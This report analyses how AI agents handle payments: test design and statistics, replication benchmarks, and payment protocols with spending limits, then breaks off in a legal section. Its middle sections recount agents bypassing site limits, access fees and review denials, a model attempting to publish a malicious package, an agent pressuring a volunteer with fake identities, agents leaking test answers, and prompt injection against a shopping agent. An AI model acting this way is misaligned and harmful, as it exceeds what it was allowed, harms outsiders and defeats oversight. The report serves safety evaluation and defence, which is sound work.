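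Chen and colleagues ran the first detailed test with real money in November 2026. Of the five models that made no money errors, Astra has the earliest release date, 2 September. Claude Fable 5.1, which ARC Prize lists one day earlier, made money errors on four of the 80 tasks. The result supports a date of 2 September 2026 or earlier for reliable handling of tiny purchases through a documented payment tool. The ability could be much older, because the researchers didn't test Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any of the leading models from the spring, and some of those might also have passed.

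The test also doesn't show whether the ability arrived suddenly, because it ranks twelve models in a single month, and most of them were released within a few months of each other. Their money errors ranged from none to 28, which reflects differences in size and developer as much as progress over time.

The dates when a product is released and when agents are permitted to use a capability can differ from the date when a test measures it. Well before November, developers could fund an x402 wallet and let an agent pay from it without approving each purchase, so the product came before the test that measured how well agents did this. When Wallet was released in November 2026, ordinary ChatGPT users could let an agent make only purchases they approved. OpenAI has given no date for letting agents buy within limits that the owner sets in advance.

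### Dates for both together

The egg purchase is also the earliest candidate for combining the two abilities, since Operator used Instacart's website and then paid. But Instacart is a well-known shop with a conventional checkout, and nobody has shown that it was unfamiliar to the model. If using any live website counts, agents had combined the abilities at least once by February 2025, but the purchase doesn't qualify if the software must be demonstrably new to the agent.

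Andon Market, the San Francisco gift shop, is a stronger candidate from April 2026, because some of its suppliers' ordering pages may well have been new to its agent. But accounts differ on how much of the agent's work people approved, and no published record lists the website where the agent made each payment.

No repeatable test has yet required an agent to handle something verified as new to it while also making payments that nobody approves, so there is no test date or trend for the two abilities together. The later of the dates on which an agent passed separate tests can't be used instead. Astra had passed both kinds of test by November, but the games used to test novelty involved no money, and the payment tool came with instructions.

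Researchers could quickly fill in part of the missing history by running older models as well as current ones on a new test. Results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sol and Astra, all tested with the same harness and the same shops, would show whether the combined ability rose steadily or jumped. The companies would have to keep the older models available long enough to be tested.

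## How the whole ability could be tested

A test of the whole ability would give an agent software it has never seen and have it work out how to pay and make the payment without human approval. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models for security risks, published the closest official test in April 2025. The test covers parts of this ability, though AISI built it to study a different danger.

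### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench* covers autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. AISI reasoned that this would require four abilities: getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its access. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks covering these abilities. In one, the agent has to sign up with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers, and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to produce a fake ID and a matching selfie to pass an identity check like the ones banks run on new customers.

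AISI tested seven leading models of the time. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of nine. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has about an even chance of passing, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Such an agent has the ability in some sense, but it is too unreliable to be trusted with a payment card.

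The models were good at navigating computing providers' websites and making cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, which would have made it hard for them to open an ordinary bank account. AISI expected better image generators to change this.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were strongest at obtaining money and computing power. The results are grouped by stage, so they don't show whether any model passed the identity check. These models are all at least a year older than the current ones, and no post title on AISI's blog from January to late October 2026 points to newer replication results.

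Even with current models, RepliBench would be a poor test of unfamiliar tools, because it uses Amazon's sign-up page, which is very familiar. It also tests each part of the ability separately. AISI cautions that a model that passes every part might still fail at the whole, although one that fails a necessary part probably can't do the whole. RepliBench also tests forging an ID, which an agent legitimately spending its owner's money doesn't need to do because it starts with a working card.

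A run in one of Anthropic's hacking exercises came closer by accident. Claude Mythos 5 wanted to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model couldn't find a free number, tried and failed to get money for one in several ways, and finally found an email provider that didn't require a number. The websites were real, although the model believed they were part of the exercise. The model never bought a number, but the need to buy one arose during a task about something else, which a test that always tells the model to buy something would miss.

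### Joining the two abilities

A combined test needs shops that no model has trained on. Jin and colleagues have already generated 182 working applications automatically, so building a few hundred shops after a model's training has ended seems practical. The shops would also have to work differently from one another, because a hundred shops that share one checkout under different names would test the agent on only one new checkout.

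The agent would get a browser, an email inbox, a card and a small balance of digital currency, but no ready-made function for paying. One shop might take cards only from registered buyers, another might email an invoice, and a third might quote a price through x402. The agent would have to find out how to pay each one. In some tasks, the instructions shouldn't mention a purchase.

The account can hold real or simulated money, but it should hold more than the budget in the instructions so that testers can see whether the agent overspends. Most sellers should be honest, but the rest could use tricks like the repeat charges in the Agent Money Benchmark. A few honest shops should have ordinary faults, such as a payment page that freezes. Nobody approves anything or answers questions, but the agent can always stop and report why it didn't buy.

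Testers could run the same purchases in four versions, with a familiar or a new shop, and with or without a ready-made payment tool. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of purchases with a familiar shop and a payment tool, 90% when only the shop is new, and 92% when only the tool is missing. If the two difficulties didn't interact, the agent should succeed on about 84% of purchases with both (0.90 × 0.92 / 0.98). A measured rate of 70% would mean that the combination causes additional failures.

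### What to count

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) separates tests of what a model can do from safety tests, which measure how prone it is to cause harm. A test of purchasing has to measure both, so it needs more than a success rate. For the company that renews its software licence for 40 employees, the outcomes might be:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent renews 40 seats at the agreed price and reports the cost correctly |
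| Money error | It renews 50 seats, or pays the same invoice twice |
| Unauthorised purchase | It renews the licence when the company asked only for a quote |
| Correct refusal | It stops because the only price on offer exceeds the budget |
| Needless refusal | It rejects an honest seller |
| Taking without paying | It gets round the payment page and activates the licence |

Claude has done something similar to the last outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which the model worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. If a test measured only the agent's spending, such a run would look like a saving.

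Suppose 70 of 100 tasks should end in a purchase and 30 in a refusal. An agent that refuses everything never spends money wrongly and gets all 30 refusals right, but it is useless. Another agent makes 67 of the purchases correctly, gets two wrong and gives up on one. It correctly refuses 27 of the remaining tasks but pays in three. The owner needs to know both that this agent handled 94 tasks properly and that it spent money wrongly in five.

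A program can grade most runs by comparing the shop's orders, the payment records and the agent's own report. Dong and colleagues also want logs that reviewers can replay, including screenshots and tool responses, because reviewers may otherwise be unable to tell a wrong click from a broken website. People should check a sample of the recorded successes as well as the failures.

### How many clean runs are enough

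If an agent makes no money errors in *n* independent runs, its highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n* by the formula used for the banks' pilots, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors a year at that limit, for 200 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | About 7 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five years |

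The first row applies to the five models that made no money errors in Chen and colleagues' 80 payment tasks. Their paper uses a slightly more cautious method, the two-sided Wilson interval, which would put the limit at 4.6%. A single error raises the number of runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% to about 4,700.

The cost depends mainly on how long the tasks are. GPT-6 Astra averaged $1.15 per run on those payment tasks, so 3,000 runs would cost about $3,500. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged $72 per run on OSWorld 2.0's long office tasks, and 3,000 runs at that rate would cost $216,000. The cost per run of buying from an unfamiliar shop would probably be between these two figures.

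Repeating a small set of tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but it provides less evidence. Running 80 tasks 38 times each gives 3,040 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1, a standard correction divides 3,040 by 1 + 37 × 0.1, or 4.7. The test then provides as much evidence as about 650 independent runs and can rule out only error rates above 0.5%.

The overall error rate also depends on how many sellers are dishonest. An agent that errs on 0.1% of honest sales and 10% of dishonest ones has an overall error rate of 0.2% if one seller in 100 is dishonest, and 2.1% if one in five is. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that owners can estimate the overall rate in the markets they use.

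Even 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence that very rare disasters won't happen. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for unauthorised access to real systems and found it in six, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a test with 3,000 runs would have only a 12% chance of including one.

### Leaked tasks

A test loses its value if the agent has already seen the tasks, and OpenAI's hacking tests suggest how large the effect might be. On ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen such flaws in training, so it also tested them on flaws from June to August 2026. Both scored far lower on those, and Astra fell to 39.0%. Earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder. But a buyer who had seen only the scores on the older flaws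 would have badly overestimated both models.

An agent can also look up the answers during the test. Dong and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They recommend that testers who host their own websites let the agent reach only approved addresses. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Agents can also leak tasks to one another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which one agent left public messages on the programming site GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Such leaks also undermine the 3/*n* calculation above, which assumes that no run affects another. Testers could reset everything between runs and use each batch of shops only once.

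### Agents that recognise a test

The newest evidence goes against the idea that an agent may behave better when it believes someone is testing it. Hsu and Arnesen found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. These were long tasks in which the agent ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

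In a shop, an agent might turn away honest sellers if it thinks the test is about fraud, or skip the checks if it thinks the test is about speed. Claude Fable 5.2's suspicion of its suppliers in Vending-Bench fits the fraud case. Testers could measure the effect of such beliefs by including a sentence about the objective in a random half of the runs.

Some models seem to be growing more aware of being tested. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state indicated that, in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse,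 and without that information it is hard to know how to correct a test score for it.

Hiding the test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had confined to a closed environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. This false belief doesn't fully explain its conduct, because the model still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. An agent that thinks its money is fake might spend it carelessly, and testers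 can't assume that correcting the belief would make it more careful.

### A harness that hides ability

A test can also make agents look less able than they are. The Decoder reports an AISI study in which larger computing budgets raised agents' success by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, with the newest models gaining disproportionately. AISI says in its trends report that it spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness for hacking tasks. Success rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the model needed only about 13% as much text to match a result it had reached with an unimproved harness. Astra gained even more from a change of harness on ARC-AGI-3.

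In a test of payments, a weak harness can make an agent look safe, because an agent that runs out of steps before the checkout makes no payment errors. Testers should therefore report how many runs reached a point where the agent could pay, and calculate the error rate from those runs. It would be better to test the agent both in a released product, which shows what customers would experience, and in the strongest harness the testers can build, tuned on shops that aren't in the test.

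### Realism and harm

Testing agents on live shopping sites would give the most convincing results, because fraud filters, changing prices and declined cards are hard to imitate. But other people would bear the consequences of the agents' mistakes.

Anthropic's October report shows how this happens even when nobody is testing attacks. Besides getting round tokens and fees, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported earlier. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*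 (2026). This protects outsiders, but those evaluations can no longer show how Claude behaves in a real shop.

AISI deliberately left internet access open in its July hacking test to see what the models could do at full strength. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary shopping.

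In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep. This also applies to purchasing tests, where the refusal tasks are impossible by design because no seller is within budget or the approved one has closed. These tasks are the most likely to lead an agent to use someone else's credit or get round the payment page, so they should be the last ones run on live websites.

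Newer models may be safer here, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

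A sensible compromise is to test in stages. The thousands of runs needed for the statistics can use simulated money in closed copies of shops. A few hundred more could use real cards and real digital currency in shops that the testers own, so that the money comes back to them. The simulated sellers in the Agent Money Benchmark shared one wallet in a similar way. Only after these stages would the agent buy from a small number of outside shops that have agreed to take part and are willing to refund the purchases.

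Monitoring can limit damage at each stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar monitor could stop a dangerous purchase without breaking the rule against human help, provided the testers record the run as stopped and don't credit the agent with caution it didn't show.

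### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish frameworks that tie safeguards to measured abilities, so a test like this could in principle trigger them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra meets, but a model could meet it without being able to buy anything. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists seven areas of risk. Spending isn't one of them, though self-replication is, and that usually requires getting money or computing power.

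Neither example specifies a level of autonomous spending or resource acquisition at which a developer would have to act. Some laboratory's framework could still include one, since OpenAI's announcement covers one model's result and the list of seven risks isn't a complete set of company policies.

A useful threshold would have to distinguish agents that spend their owner's money from agents that can obtain their own. Rates of money errors and unauthorised purchases are the natural measures for the first kind, but a better measure for the second is whether the agent can earn more than it costs to run. Astra earned many times its running cost in Vending-Bench's simulated market, whereas Andon Market, with real customers, took in far less than the cost of its AI.

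## Technical limits on what an agent can spend

How much money a mistaken or deceived agent can lose depends on what has to happen between its decision and the payment. A purchase can meet six kinds of limit, roughly in this order:

| Limit | Where it operates | If the model is mistaken or deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Training to ask first | The model | Can fail, because the same model decides whether to ask |
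| Confirmation rule | The product | Holds if the payment can't proceed without approval, but the person may approve the mistake |
| Automated review | A separate program that checks proposed actions | Stops some errors and misses others |
| Restricted credential | The payment provider | Holds |
| Cap and seller list | The payment provider and the shop | Holds, but allows a bad purchase within the limits |
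| Fraud check | The bank and the shop | Catches mainly purchases that look unusual |

### Training, confirmation and automated review

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps in its instructions but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. This safeguard works only when the model recognises that a decision is consequential. If Astra thinks that clicking a "Reserve" button costs nothing, it has no reason to ask. Text planted on a page could also convince it that the user has already agreed.

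A product can enforce confirmation outside the model, as ChatGPT Wallet does by withholding the payment token until the owner approves. OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside Astra that check its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. For developers using the model through the API, the task stops, so an unattended agent would not complete the purchase.

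OpenAI measured how much automated review helps in an internal safety test of computer use. The test isn't specific to payments, and OpenAI chose its tasks because they tend to make models misbehave. Without review, the failure rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra. It was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. Auto-review, which can deny an action the agent proposes, reduced Sol's failure rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%.

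Review therefore removed about 80% of Sol's failures but only 25% of Astra's. If it had removed 80% of Astra's too, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 0.5%. Perhaps the reviewer mostly catches obvious failures, and Astra has few of those. The difference could also be partly chance, since Astra's drop of 0.6 percentage points would be only about two runs in a test of 300. Either way, multiplying a model's error rate by a reviewer's miss rate is not a reliable way to estimate how often the two will fail together. The better model also mattered more than the reviewer, because Astra without review failed less often than Sol with it.

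OpenAI measured these error rates by testing the models from different companies in a simple research set-up without the usual confirmations, and it warns that the rates can differ in the full product that customers use.

A review is also useless if the agent responds to a denial by finding another route, as GPT-5.5 did when a pop-up blocked it on a hotel site. OpenAI tested for this by making Auto-review easy to evade and the task impossible to finish without evading it. Astra never tried to get around a denial. Sol did so in 0.29% of cases on OpenAI's circumvention test.

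### Credentials that fit one purchase

A payment token valid only for $119 at one shop protects the owner even if the agent is fooled. If planted text persuades the agent to send the token to another shop, the payment provider's software rejects the charge without any input from the model.

This protection disappears when the agent has broader access. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to the shop account that the owner approved weeks earlier. The shop ships the shirt because the access is valid and the instruction not to buy never left the agent company's system. A payment provider can enforce an instruction only if the instruction reaches it in a form that a program can check.

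### How AP2 records what the user allowed

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to put such instructions into a form that shops and payment companies can verify. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards. Version 0.2, released with the donation, added support for payments made while the user is away (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

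The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one specific order.

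A purchase involves two parties besides the agent, the shop and the shop's payment processor. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card and decides whether to release a payment token. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model for the trusted surface and requires every party to verify mandates with ordinary, predictable code.

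### A pair of shoes for up to $120

Suppose a runner wants waterproof shoes for a race on Saturday and will pay up to $120, including delivery. The shoes she likes cost more than that today, so she wants the agent to buy a pair if the price falls while she is at work. The purchase could go as follows:

1. The agent finds three suitable pairs at two shops. It drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from that list and an open payment mandate for up to $120 to either shop.
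2. The trusted surface shows her these limits. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. One pair drops to $112, plus $7 for delivery. The agent puts it in a basket, and the shop signs a record of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate for that order and a closed payment mandate for $119. Both contain a code calculated from the shop's record, which ties them to the order.
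5. The credential provider checks that $119 is within the limit and that the shop is on the list. It then issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If she were present, the agent would fill the basket. She would then see the exact shoes and the $119 total on the trusted surface and sign the two closed mandates herself. There would be no open mandates, and the agent would sign nothing.

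| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | One pair from a list of three, at either of two shops | The runner | The shop |
| Open payment | Up to $120 to either shop | The runner | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The exact order | The agent if she is away, the runner if she is present | The shop |
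| Closed payment | $119 to one shop from one card | The agent if she is away, the runner if she is present | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |

In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf after she approves. The company then has to prevent the agent from accessing its signing key, because an agent with that key could sign its own permission.

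### A valid purchase of the wrong shoes

Suppose one of the three pairs comes in waterproof and ordinary versions, and the agent puts the ordinary version's product number on the list. The runner recognises the shoe's name and approves. The agent then buys that pair for $119 from a permitted shop. Every check passes because the signatures match, the product is on the list and the price is below the limit, but the runner gets shoes that leak.

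The shoes could also arrive on Tuesday, three days after the race. AP2's two standard limits for a checkout mandate restrict which sellers the agent may use and which items and quantities it may buy. Neither covers delivery dates or refunds. Developers can define new limits, but a shop must treat a limit as failed if it doesn't recognise it. If the runner uses new limits to describe what she wants more precisely, more shops may turn the agent away or ask her to approve the order herself.

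Writing the limit down can introduce mistakes too. The rules for AP2's price range require amounts in whole cents, so $120 should be written as 12000. But an example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software writes 12000 and another's reads it as dollars, the runner has authorised $12,000.

Mastercard identifies translating a person's intent into enforceable limits as the decisive challenge in purchases by agents (Mastercard). An agent has to do this before the mathematical protection begins. If it misunderstands the request, the signatures protect the wrong limits, and a person could catch the error only by reading the trusted surface carefully.

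### Limits on the total

A $120 cap on a single payment doesn't necessarily limit the agent to $120 in total. Suppose the first shop's page freezes after the agent submits the order. The agent assumes the order failed and uses the same open mandates to buy the shoes from the second shop for $118. Each shop sees one valid purchase, but the runner has paid $237.

AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate in this way unless it has a receipt confirming that the first attempt was rejected. However, the agent's own software is mainly responsible for following this rule. The credential provider sees both requests and may refuse the second, but the protocol doesn't require it to. AP2's developers suggest having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it, which would stop the second order even if the model tried to place it.

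For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. If the runner allows one payment of up to $120 a month for a year, the agent could spend up to $1,440. A total budget of $1,000 would stop it after eight payments of $120, because a ninth would bring the total to $1,080. This works only if a person or system other than the model keeps the running total.

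The same problem arises with wallets that pay through x402, where the balance is the only limit that always holds. A wallet holding $20 can make 20,000 payments of a tenth of a cent. An owner who wants a budget of $2 a day has to track spending in software that sits between the model and the key that signs payments. A budget written only in the agent's instructions offers no protection if the agent forgets it or is deceived. If the agent can reach the key directly, it can also bypass the software's budget.

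AP2 provides a sample program in which an agent pays through x402 while its user is away, so mandates could in principle supply these budgets. The developers say the two protocols will align more closely over time. Until then, the simplest protection is to keep little money in the wallet and top it up often.

### The Visa and Mastercard schemes

Visa and Mastercard both issue tokens tied to a particular agent, and both compare what the agent does with what the cardholder approved. Their published designs differ mainly in where the record of that approval is kept. Visa keeps it on its own platform, while Mastercard is promoting a signed record, called Verifiable Intent, that banks, shops and networks can each check for themselves.

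VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* describes limits on the amount an agent can spend and the category of merchant. One example is a flight to Cancún for under $500. A category limit is much looser than a list of named sellers. If the runner allowed any shoe shop up to $120, the agent could still buy from one that had planted text to deceive it.

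Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and made it compatible with AP2. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how the parties communicate what the user allowed, and Verifiable Intent provides verifiable evidence of that permission. Verifiable Intent has three layers, according to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol. The card's issuer signs a record of the cardholder's identity, which lasts about a year. The cardholder signs the limits, which last about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase and from 24 hours to 30 days for an agent acting alone. The agent then signs the action it takes.

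A thirty-day mandate is reasonable for someone waiting for a price to drop, but it gives an attacker a month to deceive the agent. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. In its example, the mandate for buying a $199 sneaker has a $200 limit and expires after an hour.

Verifiable Intent also can't enforce some of a buyer's product choices. The project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, lists the amount, payee and merchant as limits that a machine can enforce, but treats the product's name, brand and colour as descriptive. A network using these checks would stop a $130 charge that exceeded the buyer's limit or a payment to an unknown shop, but not an order for shoes in the wrong colour.

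The schemes are starting to overlap. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect also handles other networks' cards and accepts payments made through several agent protocols (The Paypers, *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) describes work by Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International to connect their protocols. This should help when one company doesn't recognise limits written by another.

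### Fraud checks come last

Any party to an AP2 payment can challenge it, even when the mandates are valid. For example, the cardholder's bank can ask for extra proof of identity. The challenge goes to the user on a trusted surface, and the agent can't answer it alone, so a purchase meant to happen unattended has to wait for the user.

Fraud systems are designed mainly to detect thieves. A stolen card used in an unfamiliar city looks suspicious, but a $119 order for running shoes to the owner's usual address doesn't, even if the shoes are the wrong ones. These checks are better at catching an agent that makes 40 purchases in an hour than one that places a single ordinary-looking order by mistake.

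Banks could judge such payments better if they knew an agent was involved. The card standards body EMVCo may develop a marker for agent payments and a way to identify the agent, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo has also proposed a shared record of the consumer's authorisation, which could let a bank decline a purchase that broke the consumer's rules even if it looked normal.

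### A security test of AP2

AP2's signatures prevent anyone from altering an order after the user approves it, but an attacker can try to influence the agent before then. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this with a shopping system they built on AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its task was always to find outdoor basketball shoes, and all the data were artificial.

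In one attack, a dishonest seller hid instructions in a product description. Without the attack, the system made sensible shoe recommendations in ten trials. With it, the system ranked the seller's product first in all ten, and in six of those the product clearly conflicted with the user's request. In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' stored details. This worked in two of ten trials and partly worked in three more.

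Ten successes out of ten is strong evidence against this system, since the true success rate is very unlikely to be below about 74%. The two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Neither figure is a good guide to current models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and some newer models resist such text much better.

The ranking attack also did not result in a purchase. Debi and colleagues tested the process with the user present, so the user would still have had to approve the basket and the payment. A user who had asked for basketball shoes might notice sandals at the top of the list, but would be less likely to notice that a pair of basketball shoes was poor. In either case, the mandates would have been valid.

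The researchers recommend filtering outside text before the model reads it and checking sensitive actions with software that the model can't influence. They tested an earlier design that had separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2 has since replaced these three with the open and closed mandates.

The current AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. It doesn't describe this as a response to the test, but it addresses the same weakness. The protocol now aims to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. If hidden text deceives the runner's agent while she is at work, the agent can still buy only one of the three pairs she approved, for no more than $120, as long as something also prevents a second order.

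That is an improvement over an agent with a saved card. It helps less if the attack comes before she signs, while the agent is drawing up the list, because the dishonest seller's shoes could then be on the list she approves.

The test system leaked customer details because it let a language model decide whose data to release. Version 0.2 requires mandates to be verified in ordinary code. The same principle could help prevent such leaks, but a developer would have to apply it to stored data.

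### Approving each purchase or setting limits

Approving each purchase lets a person catch mistakes that spending limits would allow, such as buying ordinary shoes instead of waterproof ones. Setting limits in advance caps the loss even if nobody is watching. Which method is better depends on how many purchases the agent makes and how carefully its owner reads each approval request.

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year at an average of $60 and gets 2% of them wrong. Those four bad purchases cost $240. If the owner spends 20 seconds reading each request and catches half of the mistakes, they save $120 for a little over an hour of work a year, which seems worth it. But in Anthropic's experiment with programmers, most people approved a dangerous command, and they refused less often as the prompts accumulated. If the owner's attention fades and they catch only one mistake in ten, they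 save $24 for the same amount of work.

If someone attacks the agent, an owner who approves everything can lose the entire balance or credit line, whereas a $200 monthly budget limits the loss to $200 a month however convincing the attack is. But an agent can still waste the whole budget on permitted products from permitted sellers, and the owner may not find out until the parcels arrive.

Some purchases also can't wait for approval. Google gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale, where the owner could lose the seats if the approval request arrives during a meeting. Approving each purchase would also be impractical for an agent that buys data for a tenth of a cent at a time.

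Many people don't yet want to give up the final decision on a purchase. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Mastercard puts the share willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously at one in ten. The last two figures may differ because of the questions' wording, since a person could still check a payment that an agent authorises.

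Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Umoh in an interview for *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that he wants to bring people "back into the loop" so that they can refuse if an agent goes wrong. Umoh gives the example of an agent booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong date but within its budget. A spending cap wouldn't stop that purchase, but a person asked to approve it has a good chance of noticing the date.

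Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. The owner could carefully approve a budget and a list of sellers once, then let the agent handle routine orders within those limits. For anything else, the agent would fill the basket and ask the owner to sign, which AP2 already supports. The owner would get fewer requests and be more likely to consider each one carefully.

Price shouldn't be the only reason to ask the owner for approval. A nonrefundable $90 ticket needs more attention than a returnable $110 pair of shoes. AP2 has no standard limit based on refundability, so for now the product would have to identify nonrefundable purchases itself and ask. The protocol also leaves open the legal question of whether signing a mandate makes the owner responsible for the agent's mistake.

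## Legal rules on payments made by agents

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight on 12 March for up to $400. The agent enters 03/12, but the booking page puts the day before the month, so the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 3 December. The ticket costs $310, and the airline is on the traveller's list of approved airlines. The legal question is whether the traveller authorised this purchase by approving a goal and a limit, without seeing the purchase itself.

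The traveller could try to recover the $310 from the airline, the bank or the company that provides the agent, and different rules govern each claim. Few of those rules mention AI agents, so lawyers mostly have to apply laws written for borrowed cards and automated ordering systems.

### Claiming from the airline

United States law has long recognised contracts made by software. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows an electronic agent to form a contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms.

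The airline can argue that the traveller chose the agent and gave it the task, so the agent's booking counts as the traveller's. The traveller can reply that a December flight was outside the task. But the airline saw only an ordinary booking and had no way to know what the traveller had asked for.

The state law also lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's automated system. They must act promptly, and the system must have given them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The airline's page probably showed the date before payment, which would defeat the claim. It is also uncertain whether a mistake by the traveller's agent counts as the traveller's own.

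A more ordinary rule may solve the problem for airline tickets, though it doesn't cover concert tickets. US transport rules require airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, if they book at least a week before departure. A traveller who reads the confirmation the same evening could therefore get the money back even on a "non-refundable" fare.

### Claiming from the bank

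The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled. In its view, people who hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. The details depend on how the agent pays:

| Payment | Main US rules | Likely result for the wrong ticket |
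|---|---|---|
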